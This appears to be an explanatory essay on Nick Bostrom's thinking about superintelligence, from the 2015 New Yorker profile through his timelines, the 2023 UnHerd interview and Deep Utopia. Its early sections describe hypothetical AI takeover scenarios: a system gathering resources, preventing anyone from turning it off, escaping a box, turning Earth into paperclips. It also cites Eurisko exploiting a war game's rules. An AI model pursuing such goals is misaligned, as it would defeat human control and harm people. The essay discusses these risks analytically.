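# Nick Bostrom on superintelligence: the 2015 New Yorker profile and his later optimism

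## What did the 2015 profile record?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher, also trained in physics, logic and computational neuroscience, who works on how technology could shape humanity's long-term future. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Its staff studied questions that most departments left alone, such as what could wipe out humanity, what civilisation might become if humans survive, and how people could keep control of a very capable AI. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) describes years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty before the closure, including a hiring freeze from late 2020.

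In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a best-seller on the dangers of advanced AI. The New Yorker ran a long profile of him in November 2015, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015). Khatchadourian followed him around Oxford and to a conference in London. The article mixes Bostrom's own words with summaries of the book and much scene-setting, and anyone who wants to know what Bostrom thought in 2015 has to distinguish between them.

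### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Machines might reach this level through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself, the improved version designs a better one still, and machine intelligence quickly surpasses the human level. Bostrom thinks this could end in an existential catastrophe. He introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002 to cover risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential.

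In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the book's argument, the steps run roughly like this:

1. An intelligence explosion is a serious possibility.
2. The machine that comes out of it could bring any resources on Earth under its control, humans included.
3. Intelligence doesn't settle goals. A very capable system could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
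4. Very different final goals give a system reason to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and its own survival (the instrumental convergence thesis).

The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. This guarded wording describes what could plausibly happen if nobody finds a way to prevent it, without giving a date or probability.

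People tend to resist step 3 because they think a machine that clever would surely understand what we want. Bostrom agrees that it would, but in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Fitch about the book, he distinguishes two things that "empathy" can mean, knowing what other people feel and caring about it. Psychopaths can be good at knowing what others feel without caring. His best-known illustration is an AI given the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, which turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories without needing to hate or misunderstand anyone.

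This raises the control problem, now usually called alignment, of how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. Bostrom told Fitch that he wouldn't rely on locking the AI in a box or keeping secrets from it. He thinks its motives have to be right, so that it is still safe if it gets out. But nobody can write down everything people care about, with all the trade-offs, and get it right the first time. So he finds an indirect method attractive, in which the AI works out what people would have asked for if they had been smarter, known more, and had 40,000 years to think it over.

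### Danger

Khatchadourian introduces the danger with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on fielding thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and beat its human opponents in a national tournament. They insisted on a change of rules, but the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Although nowhere near superintelligent, Eurisko shows how a system can satisfy its objective in a way that appals the people watching.

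A far more capable system, even one whose only goal is to win a game, might develop what Bostrom calls instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, inventing technology, or preventing anyone from turning it off. This part of the case appears in Khatchadourian's summary, as does the line that such a machine might have about as much regard for human life as humans have for ants.

Bostrom considered a more modest design, an "oracle" that could only answer yes or no. "Would that be safer? It is not so clear," he said, since there might be "agent-like processes within it". To answer a hard question well, a system may have to form plans and test hypotheses, and by then it has started to act. He also compared the problem to fairy tales about genies, where a carelessly worded wish turns out to be a curse.

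The profile only paraphrases the claim that matters most for policy, saying Bostrom "worries" that solving the control problem will take longer than building the AI. His book opens with a fable about this. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper and protector. Because finding an owl egg looks difficult, they put off studying how to tame owls until they have one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. He gives no probability of disaster in the profile.

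### Dates

Bostrom does not give a date of his own in the profile. The article's figure comes from a poll he ran among AI researchers, whose median answer was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian calls such surveys unscientific, and Bostrom drew little from this one, saying it was "not a ridiculous prospect" that human-level AI could arrive within the lifetime of people alive in 2015.

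That was a middle position at the time. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought AI was "eons away", and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told Bostrom he expected it "no sooner than 2070". Richard Sutton, another prominent researcher, gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had mocked the fear of AI as a "Frankenstein complex", said much of the disagreement was about time scale.

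Bostrom's more distinctive point was that there might be little warning. In his scenario, researchers work for decades to build AI that matches a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then "the village idiot". The last of these has a brain "almost identical" to a scientific genius's, so the final step might be trivial for an engineer, even though the gap looks enormous on a human scale. Progress could therefore seem slow and raise no alarm until "we are just one step away" from something radically superintelligent, a forecast that the following decade tested. If he was right, a median date as distant as 2050 was no reason to wait, because a clear signal would come too late to solve a problem that takes longer to solve than AI takes to build.

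### Strategy

Bostrom wanted work on controlling advanced AI to start early, and his strategic remarks in the profile are mostly complaints about people who saw no need for that. When he addressed AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, a man in the audience objected that we can't even control computer worms, and that we would end up working with advanced AI, or for it, without necessarily containing it. Bostrom answered that some people think the problem is hopeless and others think it will solve itself, and that both groups conclude "we don't have to make any effort now".

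Bostrom was also uneasy about the growing interest in nearer problems such as privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. He feared that these would "swallow up" the attention that longer-term dangers needed. Khatchadourian describes this reaction as dismay, but Bostrom's full answer is milder. He immediately added that it might be useful to build bridges to the people working on those issues.

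The practical steps in the article are research and funding for it, not a halt to AI development: an open letter from a conference in Puerto Rico calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, a pledge of ten million dollars in grants from Elon Musk, and a new policy unit at Bostrom's institute, paid for with Musk's money. Bostrom told Fitch that "panic is not what we need" and that he wanted AI developers and AI safety researchers to become a single community. He feared that developers who felt they were being treated as villains would unite in denying any risk.

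### Hope

Bostrom came to AI risk from transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind through technology. In the late 1990s he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. "The character of that is gung-ho techno-cheerleading," he told Khatchadourian, "bring it on now, where are my life-extension pills." In 2015 he wore an ankle band with the contact details of Alcor, a company in Arizona that will freeze his body after death in case later technology can revive him or upload his mind to a computer.

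At the Royal Society, Bostrom told the researchers that it "would be tragic if machine intelligence were never developed" to its full capacity, and called it the portal humanity has to pass through to reach its long-term potential. He was trying to reassure a wary audience that he was no Luddite, but the remark fits what he said afterwards, when he had nobody to reassure. Walking in St James's Park, he speculated about "extremely valuable mental states" beyond the reach of our "three-pound lumps of cheesy matter". He had expressed such hopes in earlier essays.

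In the park he also explained why so little of this came through in his public message. He said that the risks get more discussion than the upsides, but "not necessarily because the upside is not there". There was more to say about risk, and probably more use in describing the pitfalls so that people could steer around them than in working out how to "furnish the great palace a thousand years from now". He also doubted that anyone could draw up a detailed blueprint for utopia, and gave the example of great apes who, weighing whether to evolve into humans, might have listed "a lot of bananas" as the main advantage.

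In the 2015 profile, Bostrom said on the record that he emphasised danger partly because he judged it useful to write about. This is direct evidence that the gloom of his book was not his whole outlook.

### The expected-value argument

In the profile, Bostrom's priorities look most extreme in one calculation. As Khatchadourian reports it, if there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, then cutting an existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives.

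The sum comes from Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and the number of future lives there is 10⁵², vastly more than trillions. It goes as follows:

- A 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² lives is worth 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation.
- A billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻²⁰.
- Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's stated answer, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰, which understates his own case by a factor of ten billion. Readers on a forum caught the discrepancy in a thread called *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. His conclusion depends entirely on an enormous total number of lives, and the magazine's "trillions" is far too small. With a total of one trillion lives, the same calculation gives a ten-billionth of one life.

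It also depends on counting those 10⁵² lives at all. None of these people exist yet, and most never will unless things go a certain way. An impersonal evaluation includes everyone who might ever live, whereas a person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had worked out what each view implies.

On the impersonal view, every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least ten trillion possible lives, by Bostrom's most conservative estimate. He argues that this favours safety over haste, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. Whether humanity gets there at all therefore matters much more than when. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he thinks that reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point would outweigh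 a delay of that length.

On the person-affecting view, reducing the risk of extinction is worth far less. Extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years from each of some six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in total, a loss Bostrom puts "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. The tiny cut in risk from the profile, 10⁻²⁰, is then worth less than a tenth of a second of one person's life. Bostrom adds that some people alive now might survive to enjoy the far future if technology defeats ageing in time, in which case they too have a great deal to lose. Even if each of the six billion stood to lose a billion years, the same cut would be worth only about three weeks of life. But people can die of old age while waiting for a cure for ageing, so someone who holds this view has to balance speed against safety, whereas on the impersonal view safety always comes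 first.

Khatchadourian mentions none of this. He writes that Bostrom believes his work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else", but that claim holds only if one accepts the impersonal view.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants for the sake of argument that all possible future people count, but disputes that the cut in risk is small. He uses a more modest example from the same 2013 paper, in which humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need the risk per century to be no more than about two in a million, whereas researchers who worry about existential risk often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly minute improvement is therefore enormous, and most of it lies in centuries that nobody alive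 can influence. Thorstad notes that one could avoid this objection by holding that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Bostrom's expectation that humanity will either perish or become something far greater is fairly close to that, but the calculation in the profile doesn't include it, and it would need a separate argument.

### Who made the doomsday image?

Most of the profile's apocalyptic language is the magazine's. The printed headline is "The Doomsday Invention" and the web version is "The Philosopher of Doomsday". The profile titles its opening part "Omens", calls the institute a "bunker", describes Bostrom as trying to become a "seer", and says his book has "moments of messianic urgency". Bostrom never uses "doomsday" in the words Khatchadourian quotes from him. His closest link to the term is his doctoral work on the Doomsday Argument, a piece of probability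 theory about how long humanity is likely to last.

The most frightening image in the profile comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: "We humans are like small children playing with a bomb." The book expresses similar fear elsewhere. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Bostrom writes that "consternation and fear would be closer to the mark" than exhilaration. But he goes on to recommend "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can", as if preparing for an exam that will either realise our dreams or obliterate them. The profile doesn't include the exam comparison.

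Khatchadourian included Bostrom's hopeful remarks, many of them in the last pages, and wrote that his interest in extinction was "like an insurance agent's". Even so, a friendly reader focused on the danger. In *From The New Yorker*, Conn (2015) recommended the article on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which worked on AI risk and had Bostrom on its scientific advisory board. Conn summarised the discussion of extinction, the possibility that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, and the perils of superintelligence, but didn't mention the palace or the tragedy of never building the machines.

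## Did his estimates of the danger and the date change?

Bostrom's view of when human-level AI might arrive has clearly changed. In 2014 he thought AI researchers gave too little weight to the possibility that it would take a very long time. Since 2023 he has declined to rule out its arrival within a year or two. It is harder to say whether he also changed his mind about the danger, because he has given almost no numerical estimates of it.

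### The expert survey

The profile's "2050" comes from a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked by what year people saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out the possibility that a war or a ban stops the work. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, and these are the median answers:

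| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
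| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The median is 2050 for both the most-cited authors and the Greek association, but 2040 for the whole sample. More than two fifths of the replies came from people who had gone to a conference on building general AI, and their answers made the combined median earlier. The most-cited authors are probably the better guide to opinion in the field, but only 29 of them answered.

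In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the median estimates put too little probability on late dates. A 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. He thought it had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. A magazine writer who met him in 2014 gave the horizon as fifty to sixty years.

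### From decades to years

In a November 2023 interview for the online magazine UnHerd, Florence Read asked Bostrom how close we were to AI that humans couldn't control. He saw "no obvious clear barrier" that would stop systems from getting there "next year or the year after", but said this wasn't the most likely scenario. He reasoned that nobody knew what the next increase in scale would bring. Going from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language model, had unlocked new abilities. He also mentioned "grokking", where a system improves slowly by memorising examples, then suddenly gets much better once it picks up the underlying principle.

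This is a claim about the earliest plausible date, so we can't infer his median estimate from it. Someone who expected human-level AI around 2050, with a lot of uncertainty, could almost have said the same. But his emphasis changed a lot, from defending the late dates in the book to defending the early ones here.

He sounded firmer in 2025, when he again said that a timeline of a year or two couldn't be ruled out. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that he told the London Standard "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human. On his homepage in 2026, Bostrom calls the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off". This goes further than his earlier remarks because it is about superintelligence itself, which many of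 his survey respondents had expected to arrive years or decades after human-level AI.

In May 2026 Bostrom discussed timelines with Nicholas Thompson on a podcast. Atlantic Re:think's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe* (2026) titles that part of the conversation "Next year vs. next five years". The heading shows how far the range under discussion had shrunk since the survey, but it doesn't give Bostrom's own forecast. He has never given a median date of his own to compare with the survey's, so we can't tell how many years his expectation moved.

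### Was there no warning?

In his village-idiot argument in the profile, Bostrom claimed that the engineering step from a dull mind to a brilliant one is short, and that people might not be alarmed until that last step.

Bostrom was wrong about the warning, because the public spent years using systems that could write and reason at roughly a human level, and many people became worried. He told UnHerd he was struck by how radically public discussion had shifted in the previous six to twelve months. He put this down mainly to technical progress, since people had seen "for themselves" how much each version of GPT improved.

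The engineering claim has held up better, at least within single subjects. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. A rise that large in fourteen months looks a lot like the short final step he described.

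But AI didn't develop along the single scale he described, from mouse to chimpanzee to village idiot to genius. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Those models were already far better at mathematics than most people. A system can be above the genius in one subject and below the village idiot in another, so there was never a day when AI reached the village idiot's level and people could start counting the time left.

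Bostrom could fairly reply that the last step in his scenario, to radical superintelligence, hasn't happened yet and may still be sudden. In 2023 he still expected a fast transition, at least compared with what most people expected, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on the recording of the UnHerd interview.

Bostrom still seems worried. Beside the entry for his 2014 book, he now writes that we could have used the years since to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". He thinks it's unclear whether we can be ready in time.

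### Is there a probability to compare?

Bostrom has not given a probability of AI catastrophe both around 2015 and in recent years, so we cannot show that his estimate of the danger fell.

Bostrom gave his clearest early estimate in the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. But this number covers every cause, including nuclear war and nanotechnology, and he didn't say how much of the risk came from AI.

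The only evidence of Bostrom's estimate of the risk when he published *Superintelligence* is hearsay. In 2024 a reader recalled on a forum that Bostrom, in a lecture about the book some nine years earlier, had put the risk of doom at "less than 50%". Even if the reader remembered correctly, that could mean 2 per cent or 45 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents how human-level AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. On average, the respondents gave an 18 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave it 8 per cent. Neither figure is Bostrom's own estimate.

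Otherwise he has described the danger without giving a probability. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular essay on superintelligence, opens with a quotation from Bostrom about what may be a very difficult problem "on which quite possibly the entire future of humanity depends". In 2019 he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, as Al-Sibai recalls. In 2023 he told UnHerd that AI was "more dangerous than most people have realised". These remarks don't show whether his estimate of the probability rose, fell or stayed the same.

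The same forum reader guessed that Bostrom must think the risk has fallen, since he is pleased that more people now take it seriously. That could be right, because having more people work on the control problem should help. But he also now thinks there may be much less time to solve it, and he hasn't said which effect he thinks is larger. Claims that he has become less afraid of AI therefore depend on his tone and his choice of topics, and most of them come from the 2023 interview.

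### The fear of overshooting

Bostrom spent most of that interview talking about risks. He said governments could use AI to read everyone's messages and work out what each citizen thinks of the government, and that a regime with such tools might become impossible to overthrow. On alignment, he said a method for steering an AI has to keep working after the AI becomes smarter than the people steering it, and that "we might need to get that right on the first try".

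Read then asked about the benefits. Bostrom said that they were enormous, that it would be "tragic" if we never developed advanced AI, and that all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes a longer transcript, in which Bostrom also calls it "a kind of a portal". He had used the words "tragic" and "portal" to make the same point at the Royal Society in 2015.

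Bostrom then raised a new concern. For "the last year or so" he had been slightly worried that society might overshoot, with fear of AI growing until nobody ever builds it. He called this outcome a "permafrost". He still thought it unlikely, but less so than a year before. He reasoned that if attitudes among the public and policymakers kept changing as fast as they had in the past year, then after a few more years "we'll pretty much be there as a kind of permanent ban on AI". He thought AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, and that surveillance, propaganda and censorship technologies might then lock that orthodoxy in.

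Bostrom thought our civilisation was unlikely to stay on track long enough to wait a thousand years for AI. People might die out from something else, perhaps synthetic biology, without getting "to at least roll the die with AI".

Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban on superintelligence follows from his definition of existential risk, which doesn't require anyone to die. If superintelligence is the only way to a great future, then banning it forever would also be an existential catastrophe. In 2023 he revised his estimate of how likely such a ban was, from very unlikely to somewhat less unlikely.

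Bostrom said the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have", and he wanted society to stop there. He doubted that this was possible, because he thought public fear was "like a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control finely.

Three years later there is no permanent ban, though Bostrom had said only that one was possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one of the more striking acts of restraint so far: the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

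### AI before biotechnology and nanotechnology

Bostrom gave UnHerd a further reason not to wait too long for superintelligence. He would like it to arrive before a radical revolution in biotechnology. If very advanced synthetic biology comes first, it might kill us. If we survive that, very advanced nanotechnology might kill us, and if we survive both, we still have to face AI. If AI comes first and we survive it, he thinks it would handle the other two risks.

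Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If humanity faces all three in turn, its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If AI comes first and removes the other risks, the chance is 90 per cent.

The calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and Bostrom immediately added that things are more complicated, "because we need some time to prepare". With the numbers above, it is better for AI to come first as long as arriving early doesn't raise its own risk above about 27 per cent. If biotechnology and nanotechnology carry a risk of only 1 per cent each, that limit falls to just under 12 per cent, and even a small loss of preparation would cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore little help until someone estimates how dangerous the other technologies are and how much safer a delay would make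 AI. Bostrom estimated neither in the interview. He offered the argument as a way to think about which technologies to speed up and which to slow down.

Mowshowitz accepts the logic but disputes the estimates. He expects it to be decades before he worries more about nanotechnology or synthetic biology than about nuclear war, unless AI makes those technologies more dangerous. He also thinks AI will increase such dangers until it reaches roughly human level. One of his readers objected that other measures, such as settlements away from Earth, could also protect us from engineered plagues, so AI should get credit only for the protection it adds to those.

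Bostrom had made this argument about twenty years before people took it as a sign of new optimism. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity has to face that risk anyway. He argued that superintelligence may spare us the risks of nanotechnology if it comes first, but that we have to survive both if nanotechnology does. He concluded that we would probably minimise the total risk by developing superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care.

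*Superintelligence* makes the same case for having superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but weighs it against the extra time that a later arrival would give people to solve the control problem. Bostrom was more cautious on this question in 2014 and 2023 than in 2003. He now describes the 2003 paper on his homepage as "some cursory notes", so perhaps it shouldn't be given too much weight.

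### A reversal?

Many people took the interview as a recantation. Jordan Chase-Young posted a long extract on social media, introducing it with "FINALLY" and announcing that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post on his blog with the line "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Mowshowitz explains this as a reference to the investor Peter Thiel, who had repeatedly called Bostrom that. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described an "about-face", but also reported that Bostrom still thought the level of concern was too low and unlikely to overshoot.

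The talk of regret comes from an exchange that UnHerd left out of its edited text. In the transcript Mowshowitz quotes, Read asks Bostrom whether he regrets his focus on risk. "Yeah, because I think, now—there was this deficit for decades," Bostrom begins. He says it should have been obvious that AI would eventually succeed and be hard to control, but something like 10,000 people were building it and about five were thinking about how to control it. Now that others recognise the problem, he says, there is "less need now maybe to add more to the sort of concern bucket".

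Taken literally, Bostrom's opening "yeah" means that he regrets it, but the rest of his answer gives reasons why somebody had to concentrate on risk in 2014, and then a reason to do something else in 2023. He may have meant that he wished he had said more about the benefits all along. He may also have said "yeah" as people do when they start to answer a question, and then described a change in what the world needed from him. The second reading fits the rest of the interview better. When Read suggested that the "doomerist work" was done, Bostrom again began with "yeah" but then qualified his answer, saying that it was "always a wobbly thing", that some people still dismissed the risks, and that there should be more concern.

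Mowshowitz takes the "yeah" at face value and says it confuses him, since Bostrom's other beliefs don't seem to give him a reason for regret. He finds little new in the rest of the interview. He writes that people who worry about AI risk commonly agree that never building advanced AI would be tragic, that an overshoot is possible, and that AI could help against other dangers. But he sees a substantial shift of emphasis from an old question-and-answer session, where Bostrom answered "not any time soon" when asked whether we should build an AI.

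People disagreed about how likely an overshoot is. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field. He said that they, too, would regard never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history. But he thought it "hugely more likely" that society would do too little, and he wondered whether Bostrom believed that AI was easy to regulate or that the risk from superintelligence was fairly low. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Bensinger, and put the chance of a permanent overshoot between 1 and 10 per cent. He also suspected that the headlines had led Bensinger to overestimate how much Bostrom's views had changed.

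Much depends on whether a ban could last forever. Another of Mowshowitz's readers argued that too much caution is clearly the safer mistake, because people who are too cautious have a thousand years to correct it, while people who build a misaligned superintelligence have no time to correct theirs. Bostrom would have to answer that the people living under the ban might not be able to lift it, or might not survive long enough to try.

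## Is Deep Utopia a more hopeful view of AI?

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* came out in March 2024, four months after the UnHerd interview, and reviewers saw it as a change of mood. Ginevra Davis titled a review for Arena Magazine *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, and Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* called his approach "decidedly more upbeat". Bostrom argues that life after superintelligence could be very good, but he assumes that AI goes well and sets aside how likely that is.

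### A premise, not a forecast

On the launch page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom writes that *Superintelligence* was about what might happen if AI development goes wrong. He asks, "But what if things go right?" and invites readers to imagine that people build superintelligence without a disaster, govern it well and put its wealth and power to good use.

*Deep Utopia* is about life in a solved world, Bostrom's name for a future in which technology and good governance have removed practical problems. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he said at least three problems stand in the way. The first is alignment. The second is governance, since people could use perfectly obedient AI for war or oppression. The third is the ethics of digital minds, since some AI systems may matter morally and we might treat them badly. He said the book "just brackets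 all of that" to get to the question "What then?"

Deep Utopia is no evidence that Bostrom thinks catastrophe has become less likely. He could describe life after AI goes well without having any view on how likely that outcome is.

His comments while promoting the book don't suggest that he had become less worried either. When Greenberg asked whether recent progress had changed his view of AI, Bostrom said that *Superintelligence* had "held up really well" and that he hadn't changed his mind, although he found it a bit surprising how human-like current systems are. In *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview for The Independent, Cuthbertson asked whether we were heading for utopia or dystopia, and Bostrom replied, "We're moving towards both, rapidly."

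Greenberg also asked about "black balls", Bostrom's term for inventions that could destroy civilisation. Bostrom thought the most likely ones would come from AI that falls short of superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons, or automated surveillance and propaganda. He said he didn't know the probability.

Bostrom also gave Greenberg a reason to think the two subjects are connected. If the world blows up, everyone can agree that it's an existential catastrophe. If AI transforms the world instead, we have to ask what exists afterwards and how valuable it is. He doesn't think a good future requires humans to stay exactly as they are for millions of years, but he also doesn't want a future full of paperclips. Deciding which futures in between would be catastrophes requires a view about what makes a future good.

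### From plenty to plasticity

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia, each more radical than the one before:

- **A better-run society.** Most older utopias are of this kind. People still get sick and goods are still scarce, but the government shares them out fairly.
- **Post-scarcity.** Everyone has plenty. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages. Someone with a full fridge already has much of what they wanted.
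- **Post-work.** Machines do all the jobs, so nobody needs to earn a living.
- **Post-instrumental.** Machines can do practically everything better than people can, including the things people now do for themselves. Human effort has no practical purpose.
- **Plastic.** People can reshape anything at will, including their own bodies, feelings and desires.

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that rising productivity would leave people with hardly any work to do. But Bostrom told Greenberg that we work only perhaps 25 per cent less than people did then, and have spent most of the productivity gains on consumption, partly to keep up with the neighbours. He expects close to full unemployment if AI succeeds, even though people will still want more money, because nobody will pay a human to do what a machine does better and more cheaply.

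Even in a plastic world, no amount of growth can satisfy two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) makes the same point about coming first in a contest.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

If an AI takes your job teaching exercise classes, you face what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. You have lost your work, but you can still fill your days with things worth doing, such as exercise. His remedy is a culture of leisure, in which schools prepare children to enjoy and appreciate things rather than to be useful.

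In deep redundancy, even the things you do for your own benefit lose their practical point. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives two examples. If tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep, going to the gym makes you no fitter than staying in bed. Similarly, learning loses its point if an AI can write new skills directly into the brain.

Parenting may be the most uncomfortable case. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute parent, and that you might then be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the parenting yourself.

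Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have always had to earn money, brush their teeth and look after one another. He asks whether we would become "contented pleasure blobs" if all these needs disappeared, or whether something else would give our lives structure.

### What would still be worth having?

Bostrom builds his answer in layers, which he calls "rings of defence". He starts with pleasure, which he told Greenberg is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He also said that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try what advanced technology would offer.

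Next he adds what he calls experience texture, meaning the pleasure comes with something worth experiencing, such as beauty or understanding a deep truth. People with enhanced minds could appreciate far more than we can.

This could still be a rather passive life, so he adds activities that are valuable in themselves, and artificial purposes to make them possible. In golf, for example, getting a ball into 18 holes has no practical use, and the goal includes following the rules, so carrying the ball there by hand wouldn't achieve it. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that require them to act without help from AI.

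Some will object that these purposes are fake. Bostrom thinks other people can give us more natural ones. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, and you care about what they want, you can't send a machine instead. Traditions can work the same way, since a community may not count a ritual as continued if robots perform it. He calls this sociocultural entanglement.

He also suspects that there are "quiet values" we hardly notice now, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs hide these values, much as sunlight hides the stars during the day.

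Whether all this makes life meaningful depends on what meaning requires. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and in a post-instrumental world people would have nothing left to contribute. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, and he offers his own theory, on which it can be enough.

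### Does the case for utopia succeed?

Hammerton finds this discussion effective but unfinished. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't explain how much of them would make up for a given loss, so nobody can say whether the exchange is worth it. He also shows that at least one plausible theory of meaning allows for a meaningful life in utopia, but he doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. He therefore shows that a solved world needn't be empty, but not that it would be better than a less perfect one.

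In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that some of the proposed purposes would survive. He finds it a little gimmicky for one person to arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has a real reason to climb. He also worries about sport. Weightlifting is exciting partly because we don't fully understand talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly how much you will lift in two years, there would be little left to compete over. He much prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones without helpful machines, where a climber who falls can really die.

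The economist Robin Hanson disputes the book's premise. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he calls it "quite unlikely" that creatures like us will stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. He also expects values to change so much that Bostrom's own, which he considers typical of left-leaning academics in rich countries, will tell us little about what anyone will want by then. This seems the most damaging objection if the book is read as a prediction. Bostrom can reply that he only asked what would be good if things went well, but in that case the book gives us no reason to expect that they will.

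### A new priority, but no blueprint

*Deep Utopia* can still be seen as a change. In 2015 Bostrom thought it was probably more useful to describe the pitfalls than to work out the details of a good future a thousand years away. He then spent about six years writing a book about such a future.

He attributes this to changes in the rest of the world. He told Kirkus Reviews that discussion of the future had been "stuck at a very superficial level", where people talked about unemployment and retraining, then concluded that AI was bad or technology was good. He also saw less need to focus on the risks himself. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he says that "a lot more attention" now goes to these issues, especially AI. He had given UnHerd much the same reason for saying less about risk.

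The explanation is reasonable, but the dates don't fit it perfectly. He began the book in 2018, six years before it was published. The risks were already getting more attention then than in 2014, partly because of his own book Superintelligence, but the radical shift in public discussion that he described to UnHerd came in 2023. That shift can better explain why he finished Deep Utopia than why he began it. He told Kirkus that he hadn't planned a whole book and that it "kind of forced itself to be written", so he seems to have been driven more by curiosity than strategy.

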